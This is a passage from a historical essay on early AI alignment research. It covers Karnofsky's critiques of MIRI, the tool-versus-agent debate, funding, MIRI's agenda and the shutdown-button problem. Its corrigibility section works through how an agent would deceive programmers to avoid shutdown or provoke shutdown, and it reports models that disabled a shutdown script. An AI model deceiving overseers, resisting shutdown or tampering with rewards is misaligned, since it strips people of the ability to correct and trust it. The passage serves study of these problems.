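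Karnofsky was willing to act on a small probability if he trusted the estimate. He would, for example, pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He used "Pascal's mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and the stakes were so large that any probability he could bring himself to write down would imply that he should pay. Beckstead answered that people who cannot give an exact probability can often be confident that it is above some minimum, such as one in a million. Karnofsky could not find a minimum that he believed for the institute's chance of success.

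Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes, they were spending about $500,000 a year, were bringing in at least that much, and had no immediate plans for more. A project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky concluded that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend them to new donors, but he still wondered whether to tell existing donors to "hold" or "sell", as a stockbroker might.

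Karnofsky wanted some sign that the staff had rare abilities. If they understood general intelligence better than other people, he argued, they ought to be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff said they were trying to publish more, but cited safety, as the institute usually did, as a reason to keep general insights private. An organisation with no insights could have given the same reason. The staff agreed with Karnofsky that an infinitesimal chance of success would be no reason to support them.

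### The objections of 2012

At first Karnofsky gave his technical doubts little weight because he knew little about AI. After many conversations with the institute's supporters and with friends in technical fields, he decided the doubts were sound. Karnofsky (2012) set them out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May.

He argued that a superintelligence designed to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had done their best. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on a machine it had proved Friendly, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. The programmers might have failed to capture their values in the formal goal, or they might have captured them exactly but the values themselves might lead to catastrophe. The goal might also be right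 while the machine had a mistaken picture of the world, which nobody would notice until it had made large changes.

Karnofsky quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, the computer engineer who had worked on decision theory at LessWrong. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure, and still find errors in the proofs or in the definition of "secure". Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his 90% estimate. But the institute itself held that a small error in the goal could be fatal, and it was proposing to get a very complicated theory right without first testing it.

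He also thought that the institute's work would probably prove irrelevant. The theory of Friendliness would matter only if general AI arrived suddenly, before more limited programs had transformed the world or given researchers much better ways to study the problem. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. Programmers could judge Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how much it helped people, so making it more intelligent already meant making it more helpful.

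Karnofsky had raised this objection a year earlier with one of the institute's donors, Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who later helped to found the Cambridge centre. In a phone call, later published in edited form (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that the work was like trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said that there might be no bomb, or that what people took for defusing it might be the most likely way to set it off.

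Much of the rest of the post set out Karnofsky's doubts about the organisation. The institute had published a great deal but had never clearly answered his main objections. It had won few impressive endorsements, and he had found no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil, its best-known supporters, that agreed with its specific views. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, but he observed that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player do not show that their author can play. He also took the 2009 theft as a sign of a major failure in hiring or financial controls.

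Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as another case of Pascal's mugging. He thought reducing catastrophic risks was a fairly promising cause, but that a donor who cared about a cause did not have to support the only organisation working on it. The donor could put the money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

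### A route planner that drives

Karnofsky's most debated objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. The program does not aim to make the driver take a particular road, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

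Suppose the map wrongly shows a road across a lake. Google Maps recommends the road, and the driver sees the water and turns round. A self-driving car with the same map and scoring method, and no other way to detect water, drives into the lake. Both programs make the same mistake in the same calculation, but a person using Google Maps has a chance to catch it. Karnofsky thought a superintelligent tool could be just as helpful, and that people could use it to study how to build a safe agent.

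This protection works only if the person can recognise a bad plan. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Biologists may be unable to check even whether the protein will fold as predicted. They must then either reject the advice or take it on trust, in which case their approval adds little safety.

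Engineers could require the system to explain its plans, but then they would have to define a good explanation. A route planner rewarded for predicting arrival times correctly may start to recommend slow roads where the traffic never varies. Yudkowsky borrowed a grimmer case from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system only gives advice, but it chooses the advice for its effect on him. It tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

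Karnofsky's answer to part of this was that the tool he described only calculates and reports, and does not choose its words to bring about a result. Yudkowsky replied that this was only a description in English, and that somebody would still have to write the program that models the user and selects the explanation. He expected that program to go wrong in ways that are not apparent from the description.

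Tallinn had also objected in 2011 that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. He imagined somebody connecting a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. But he was more worried about a person using it to seize power, and he doubted that research on Friendliness would make much difference to that. Someone reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to apply a difficult theory of safety.

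Karnofsky expected AI to normally take the form of tools because nearly all the software he knew could work that way. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car adjusts its stability control without the driver's approval, and that trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. People overlook such software because they don't interact with it directly.

A contributor to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but were still "extremely non-agentic". That judgement is now out of date, since companies also sell agents. Many of these work much like Tallinn's master program, with a fairly simple piece of software that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and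 repeats the process. This supports both Tallinn's claim that the step from tool to agent is short and Karnofsky's claim that a very capable system can begin as a tool.

### What the replies answered

Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. The institute sent him 13,940 words, made up of Yudkowsky's post on tools and two pieces by Muehlhauser, its executive director: *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) and a long comment on recent improvements.

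Yudkowsky's strongest reply was to the complaint that the institute had been negligent in ignoring tools. He pointed out that Good, Minsky and Vinge had not proposed tools as the obvious solution, and that other researchers each favoured a different one. He also argued that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a Friendly agent, so the institute's work would not be wasted. But he accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design. He showed that tools have dangers of their own, but not that they are at least as dangerous as agents.

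Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and largely accepted its criticism of the organisation. The institute was looking for a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its accounts. According to a comment from the institute's side, the board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft, but reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move through several charities before one is willing to prosecute. Some readers thought these replies lacked substance, and one summed up the defence as an admission of faults and a promise to improve. That was perhaps unfair, since the institute did not yet have a record of achievement to cite.

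Muehlhauser answered the charge of irrelevance by saying that a team of specialists would learn which lines of research were likely to stay useful as AI changed. This is a reasonable hope, but Karnofsky had asked for evidence that this particular team could do it. Muehlhauser thought the objection to Friendly maximisers depended on the argument about tools. But a proof of Friendliness could contain a fatal mistake even if nobody ever built a useful tool, so the objection remained unanswered.

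One reader asked why governments could not ban dangerous AI research. Muehlhauser replied that nuclear weapons need rare materials and heavy equipment, which inspectors can track, while AI research needs only "a few computers". Eleven years later, when large training runs required large numbers of computers, the institute was asking for a worldwide ban on them.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

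In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He explained why more fully in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. The most important change was in his view of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that an important subject would have qualified experts, and that if they ignored the institute they must have strong arguments against it. He had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of those arguments.

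Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because he thought its message was much like the one the Singularity Institute had been delivering with little success. Instead it attracted much praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

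This removed a reason to doubt the danger but did not show that the danger was real. Experts may also fail to refute an argument because it is too vague, a criticism Karnofsky himself had made of the institute's arguments in 2012.

He also had a technical reason, which bears more directly on his old objection. Rapid progress in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Karnofsky had also been counting on a tool that could show its reasoning, but deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons, produced programs whose reasoning was very hard to inspect. He now saw a greater risk that tools would prove impractical, though he did not give up on them.

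Karnofsky still rejected Pascal's mugging, but he came to believe that the staff of MIRI (as the institute was now called) and FHI hardly ever relied on it. They expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for their main scenarios. One of the conversations that persuaded him was with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014. In the transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he still preferred the term "global catastrophic risks" and saw no reason to care only about existential ones.

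Two other changes made Karnofsky more willing to act on the argument. He learned from a study of 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and from talks with large foundations, that donors had sometimes achieved a great deal through long-term plans with little feedback. He knew that failures leave fewer records, but thought there were too many successes to dismiss for that reason. He had also come to respect the effective altruists, and by 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky described his changing social circle as a real but relatively minor influence. He deserves credit for raising this, though people are poor judges of how much their friends affect their opinions.

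### Open Philanthropy examines MIRI

On the same day in September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a grant of $500,000, the largest it had received. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to August and says that Open Philanthropy made it "despite strong reservations" (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2016).

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, the billionth digit of pi is either a 7 or not, but someone who has not calculated it might reasonably put the chance of a 7 at one in ten. The fifth concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

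Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, on "logical induction", so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme as a whole.

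The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

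Beckstead led the investigation, and both he and Dewey came from FHI, so MIRI had little reason to consider the reviewers hostile. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its authors. The reviewers were unimpressed, which would also have happened if the work had been unimportant.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000 partly because it was unsure of its verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI for describing the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken. However, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often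 made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. It expected to stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

After one year, Open Philanthropy (2017) increased its support, recommending $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher but described them as outstanding and interested in AI safety. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a special endorsement.

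Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. This reasoning differs from the argument Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, because a respected specialist had examined the work and liked it. But it lets a possible large success outweigh a generally unfavourable assessment, which GiveWell's original method would not have allowed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. Its view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had hardly changed.

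## Value alignment as a research agenda in computer science

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the values or intentions of the people it serves. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem in 2001, more than a decade before MIRI used that name. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers published three agendas for working on it, one from MIRI, one from the University of California, Berkeley, and one mainly from AI companies.

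The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the problem of value alignment with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The magic worked every time, including on his food. An engineer could call it reliable, because it did exactly what Midas had specified, but it was not aligned with what he wanted. Alignment depends on whether the specification is right, as well as on whether the machine meets it.

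Specifications often go wrong because they leave things out. In an essay that the Future of Humanity Institute quotes, Russell observed that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a heating controller designed only to minimize the gas bill will switch the heating off, even in January.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a finished product, a machine with good goals that it would keep however much it improved. Alignment is a relation between a system and somebody's wishes, so it comes in degrees and applies to weak systems too. By Burden's definition, a system can be aligned with a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) distinguishes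 what people intend, what they prefer, what is in their interest and what is morally right. A robot that fetches cigarettes for a smoker who asks for them does what the smoker intends, but probably not what is best for the smoker.

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua objected that all technology counts as unsafe under a definition of alignment that does not separate "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment. They proposed a definition of strategic misalignment and offered a proof that most learning algorithms then in use did not suffer from it.

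### Where the word came from

It is unclear who first used "alignment" in this sense. "User-Agent Value Alignment", a paper by Shapiro and Shachter, is listed in the contents of *Safe Learning Agents*, a 2002 symposium held by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Shapiro and Shachter started from a familiar problem in economics, in which an employer has to motivate an employee who wants something different, and replaced the employer with a user and the employee with a machine. The paper received little attention. About two decades later it had 18 citations, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*.

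The present use of "alignment" dates from late 2014. On 14 November, Russell (2014) wrote about the "value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the website Edge, and called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". MIRI's drafts changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November, according to a contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* who writes as one of MIRI's staff. The same contributor remembers Russell suggesting the term to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. Another contributor asked Russell at an event and reports that he denied coining it.

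Both reports could be true, since Russell may have passed on a phrase he had heard elsewhere. The idea is older than the phrase. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they really want.

MIRI soon dropped the word "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. The shorter name spread slowly. In 2016 Paul Christiano still preferred "AI control" for much of his work, and the Alignment Forum took its name in 2018. Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the control problem". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion concluded that almost everyone who now says "AI alignment" got the term at least partly from MIRI.

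The new term made the subject easier to present to outsiders. In the LessWrong discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, one reader imagined a company whose trading software rewrites itself. The company would gladly pay for proof that the software would keep trying to make money, but would be much less interested in an institute devoted to Friendliness and the fate of humanity, even if the research were the same. Another reader found it striking that a scientist as mainstream as Russell now held a view close to MIRI's. Others replied that the 2009 edition of his textbook had already cited Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI.

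### MIRI's agenda of 2014

MIRI announced its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein posed three questions in the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014): how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

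Soares and Fallenstein began with an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would never have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing a superintelligence, however thoroughly, would not be enough, and that people would also need to understand why it should behave well outside the tests.

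Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which would follow every possible line of play to its end and work backwards to the best move. No computer can do this, because there are far too many lines, but a programmer who knows the ideal solution knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built it. They had six topics:

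- **Realistic world models.** The standard theory of ideal learning places the learner outside the world it studies, but a real machine is part of its world. Its picture of the world may also change. Suppose its goal is to make diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If it then adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are not basic, it has to work out what counts as a diamond in the new theory.
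- **Decision theory.** This continued the work on LessWrong that had started from Newcomb's problem. Two identical programs that must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other face a similar puzzle, because they will certainly choose alike.
- **Logical uncertainty.** This concerns reasonable guesses about mathematical facts that nobody has had time to calculate.
- **Vingean reflection.** A machine that builds a more intelligent successor cannot predict its every move, because otherwise the successor would not be more intelligent. It needs general grounds for trusting the successor, and Löb's theorem makes these hard to find.
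- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible agent cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off.
- **Value learning.** Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a machine would have to learn it from examples and ask about cases that the examples leave unclear.

Soares and Fallenstein agreed with Bostrom that a machine might understand what its makers meant and still not do it. Similarly, people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Ben Garfinkel, whose criticisms Burden summarises, doubts that engineers would make much progress with such machines, because working out what an operator means is part of what makes an AI useful.

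The agenda concerned machines that choose whatever scores best by a fixed measure, become more intelligent than people and perhaps redesign themselves. It did not depend on any particular technology. The work needed logic and mathematics but no data or large computers, so a few people could do it with pen and paper. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already studying it. They also left out whatever early intelligent machines could safely do themselves. Corrigibility had to come first, because people could not trust research on preventing deception if it came from a machine that had reasons to deceive them.

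They admitted that much of the agenda looked like general AI research and might make it easier to build intelligent machines of any kind. They expected it to help far more with building aligned machines, but had no way to measure either effect. They also accepted that the work might prove irrelevant, as any early work might.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take up about half of the research team's time. The new agenda had eight topics, and Taylor (2016) noted that many of them already interested other machine learning researchers. MIRI renamed the older agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two.

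### The shutdown button

MIRI presented the work on corrigibility in *New paper* (2014) in October, before the agenda came out. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expected a corrigible agent to at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and not to deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

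"Corrigibility" (2015) examines the simplest correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Present software is easy to shut down because it can do little to prevent it. A more capable agent might disable the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a copy of itself that has no button.

Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task. If the programmers press the shutdown button first, it shuts down and gets a different score, which its designers must choose. If the agent leaves the programmers alone, there is a 50% chance they will press the button. It can instead reassure them with false reports, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes some effort and reduces the score for finishing the task to 9.

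If shutdown is worth 2, the average scores for leaving the programmers alone and for reassuring them are

leave alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

reassure: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Shutdown is worth | Leave alone | Reassure falsely | Alarm | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Deceives the programmers to avoid shutdown |
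| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 | Alarms the programmers to get shut down |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves the programmers alone |

If being shut down scores 2, the agent tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, even though the button is there in case something goes wrong. If it scores 15, the agent prefers being shut down to doing its job. In that case, if it cannot reach the button itself, it has a reason to do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

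A score of exactly 10 seems to solve the problem, because the agent gains nothing by influencing the programmers. In this example any score between 7.75 and 10.25 would work, but only because deception has a downside for the agent. If it had none, the score would have to be exactly 10. The right score also changes with the task. If the agent finds a way of doing the job that is worth 16, then 10 is too low and it will start deceiving people again. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had already looked for a way to make an AI indifferent to its own destruction, and later versions of the idea use a compensating reward to keep the two outcomes equal.

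Indifference also creates a problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as a requirement that the AI should want to preserve the switch, but an indifferent agent doesn't want to. If a wire in the switch comes loose and fixing it would lower the agent's utility by even 0.1, the agent does better to leave it loose.

Burden describes a worse problem, which is that an indifferent agent has a reason to take large risks. Suppose it could do the task in a new way that has an even chance of being worth 20 and an even chance of being worth nothing. The average is 10, no better than the safe method. But if the gamble fails, the agent can provoke the programmers into pressing the button and collect 10 for shutting down. The gamble is now worth

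0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15,

so the agent takes it, and forces a shutdown whenever it loses.

Soares and colleagues did not think penalties for deception would help, because the agent could look for a method of deception that the penalties did not cover, as with Asimov's laws. They compared this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

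Some philosophers have since defended giving an AI a high score for shutting down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes making shutdown an AI's goal, so that if it ever escapes human control it switches itself off and does no harm. The paper acknowledges that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but treats this danger as less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

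The whole problem also assumes an agent that always takes the action with the highest average score. Burden points out that people do not behave this way, so human-level intelligence does not require it. Soares and colleagues argued that almost all agents of this type would resist correction. Garfinkel replies to such arguments that most conceivable aeroplanes have some windows open in flight, but engineers build the ones with closed windows. His reply is reassuring only if engineers know how to build the safe version, which nobody did in 2015.

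### A robot that does not know what people want

Soares and colleagues gave their agent a fixed objective and then tried to make it accept correction. Russell suggested giving the robot no objective and having it try to do what a person wants while remaining uncertain what that is. The person will switch it off only if that leads to a better result, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

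Suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10, and that switching off is worth 0. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the average result is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If it lets an owner who knows better decide, the owner stops the bad plan and allows the good one:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot therefore does better to let the owner decide, provided the owner's judgement is good enough. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, the average would fall to 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Letting the owner decide also has no advantage once the robot is certain that its plan is good.

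Soares and colleagues had already found a problem with this approach. If programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them, the agent will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the questions its programmers left open, and their mistake was in the goal they specified. Russell's robot is safer because its aim is whatever the person really wants, but programmers still have to tell it what counts as evidence of that.

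*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Russell and his Berkeley colleagues, modelled value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both score according to the human's goals, but only the human knows them. In older work on learning goals from behaviour, the robot watched a person who acted as if alone, whereas in this game the person has a reason to teach. A cook might chop an onion slowly so that the robot can see how, and the robot might ask questions.

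The game also changes what a reward means in reinforcement learning, where a capable program might seize control of whatever produces its rewards. Russell (2017) proposed treating a reward as information about what the person wants, so a robot that tampered with its rewards would only lose information.

Russell hoped for a theorem showing that people are better off with such a robot. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he conceded that the phrase "provably aligned" was deliberately provocative, because proof and human values seem incompatible. A LessWrong reader objected that people's values are not provably aligned even with one another's, and that "human being" has no mathematical definition. Another replied that a machine could still serve a reasonable combination of different people's wishes. Russell planned to start with a simplified problem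 that mathematicians can solve and gradually make it more realistic, so his theorem would at first apply only to idealised people.

Russell's agenda did not depend on superintelligence, because he thought that even "subintelligent" robots would need to understand human values. He expected companies to pay for this work, since nobody would buy a household robot that might cook the family cat. A robotics student could therefore use the machines already in the laboratory to work on alignment. Russell also thought machines could learn a lot from the enormous record people have left of what they do and how others feel about it. An essay on Edge that also called for "provably aligned" intelligence suggested that a cautious machine could question people at length and study their literature before doing anything serious.

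In the summer of 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute. Value alignment was among the center's main subjects.

### Problems for a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Four of them, including Amodei and Christiano, were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on MIRI.

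"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses accidents, meaning harm that designers do not intend, and uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot may knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up or stop looking. Its owner cannot inspect everything it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that sweet wrappers are rubbish and a dropped phone is not. While trying out new ways to mop, it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Methods it learned in one building may be dangerous in another.

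"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned the fear of superintelligence but did not rely on it. The paper assumed that future systems would be more capable and independent versions of the learning programs of 2016, and it suggested experiments for each problem. Any machine learning researcher could try to build a simulated robot that leaves the vase standing, and a referee could check whether it worked. A robot that breaks the vase damages something its objective leaves out, as the system in the gas bill example does on a larger scale. MIRI found a fair amount of overlap between this agenda and its own two.

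| Agenda | Future systems | Who could work on it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | Superintelligent agents with fixed goals, perhaps able to redesign themselves | A few mathematicians and logicians |
| Russell and his Berkeley centre | Robots and other systems, weak or strong, that learn what people want | University researchers in AI and robotics |
| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | More capable and independent versions of existing learning programs | Most machine learning researchers |

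Research on small problems may not carry over to large ones. Getting a robot to avoid vases does not test whether a more capable system would deceive its owner, and MIRI was worried about failures that appear only in very capable systems. But small problems allow experiments that can show a researcher to be wrong, whereas the mathematics of an ideal agent can be correct without applying to any machine that anyone builds.

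### Puerto Rico and the first grants

By 2016 universities had begun to take an interest, largely because of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark founded it in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its opening event was a panel at MIT on the benefits and risks of future technology, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator.

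In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who had been worrying about superintelligence for years. The aim was to identify useful research. FLI circulated an open letter there, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it.

The letter recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not human extinction. An attached document listed possible research topics, from the effects of AI on jobs and the legal liability of self-driving cars to the control of superintelligent machines. The letter's wording and the range of topics meant that researchers who worked on software bugs and thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign in good conscience.

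The signatures therefore show that many AI researchers supported work on safety, which few had said publicly before, but not how many feared a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper had begun with extinction and reached research priorities later, whereas an AI researcher could accept the Puerto Rico letter without considering extinction at all. Russell had been similarly conciliatory in the essay that FHI quotes, writing that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which physicists treat as a normal part of their work.

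Musk gave FLI $10 million for research within days of the meeting, and Open Philanthropy later added about $1.2 million. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million for 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000. The total was more than ten times what the Singularity Institute had spent in 2010.

Most of the recipients were university researchers, mainly in computer science but also in law, economics and philosophy. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) gives the amount for Russell's project, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", as $342,727. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, and MIRI received $250,000. MIRI's ideas also reached applicants through the guide to research topics that FLI prepared for them, which drew on MIRI's research agenda. In March 2015 FLI published a guest post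 on that agenda, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015).

Academics could now get grants for work they described as "value alignment". It is harder to tell how much the prospect of funding also influenced what they came to believe.

### The agendas in 2025 and 2026

Companies adopted a simpler method of teaching AI what people want than the one Russell had proposed. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way, by having people compare answers and rewarding the chatbot for the kind they prefer. Hu's 2026 lectures at Stanford cover a weakness of this method. A chatbot may learn sycophancy, telling users what they like to hear, which satisfies their preferences but harms their interests.

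Researchers still work on most of the problems in "Concrete Problems", especially how to stop systems from cheating on rewards and how to supervise systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. They now also study corrigibility through experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, reported that some of OpenAI's models had disabled a script that was about to shut them down, in some trials even after being told to allow the shutdown. The models behaved like the agent for which shutdown is worth only 2, although nobody had given them such a score. They may simply have learned in training that finishing a task earns rewards.

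The mathematics of ideal agents has fared worst, and MIRI itself no longer pursues it. Russell's theorems apply to small, well-defined games, and nobody has proved anything comparable about a large language model. The 2014 agenda mostly assumed that programmers would write the machine's objective, or at least the rule by which it learns one. Burden describes how a network trained on a good objective may still pursue a different one, a further difficulty that researchers now call inner alignment.

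## Who paid, from private patrons to large foundations

A few private patrons paid for the early work. Founders of technology companies joined them from about 2014, and from 2016 a single grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the money. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced that the Singularity Institute could accept tax-deductible donations by cheque or PayPal. Twenty years later, one donor gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Several of these donors also backed the companies that now build the most advanced AI.

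Campos and Schiff trace this funding from the beginning, but some of their details are wrong. They date FHI to 2003 and *Superintelligence* to 2013, whereas Sandberg, who was there, gives 2005 and 2014. They also name Yudkowsky as the Singularity Institute's only founder, leaving out the couple who first funded it.

### Private patrons

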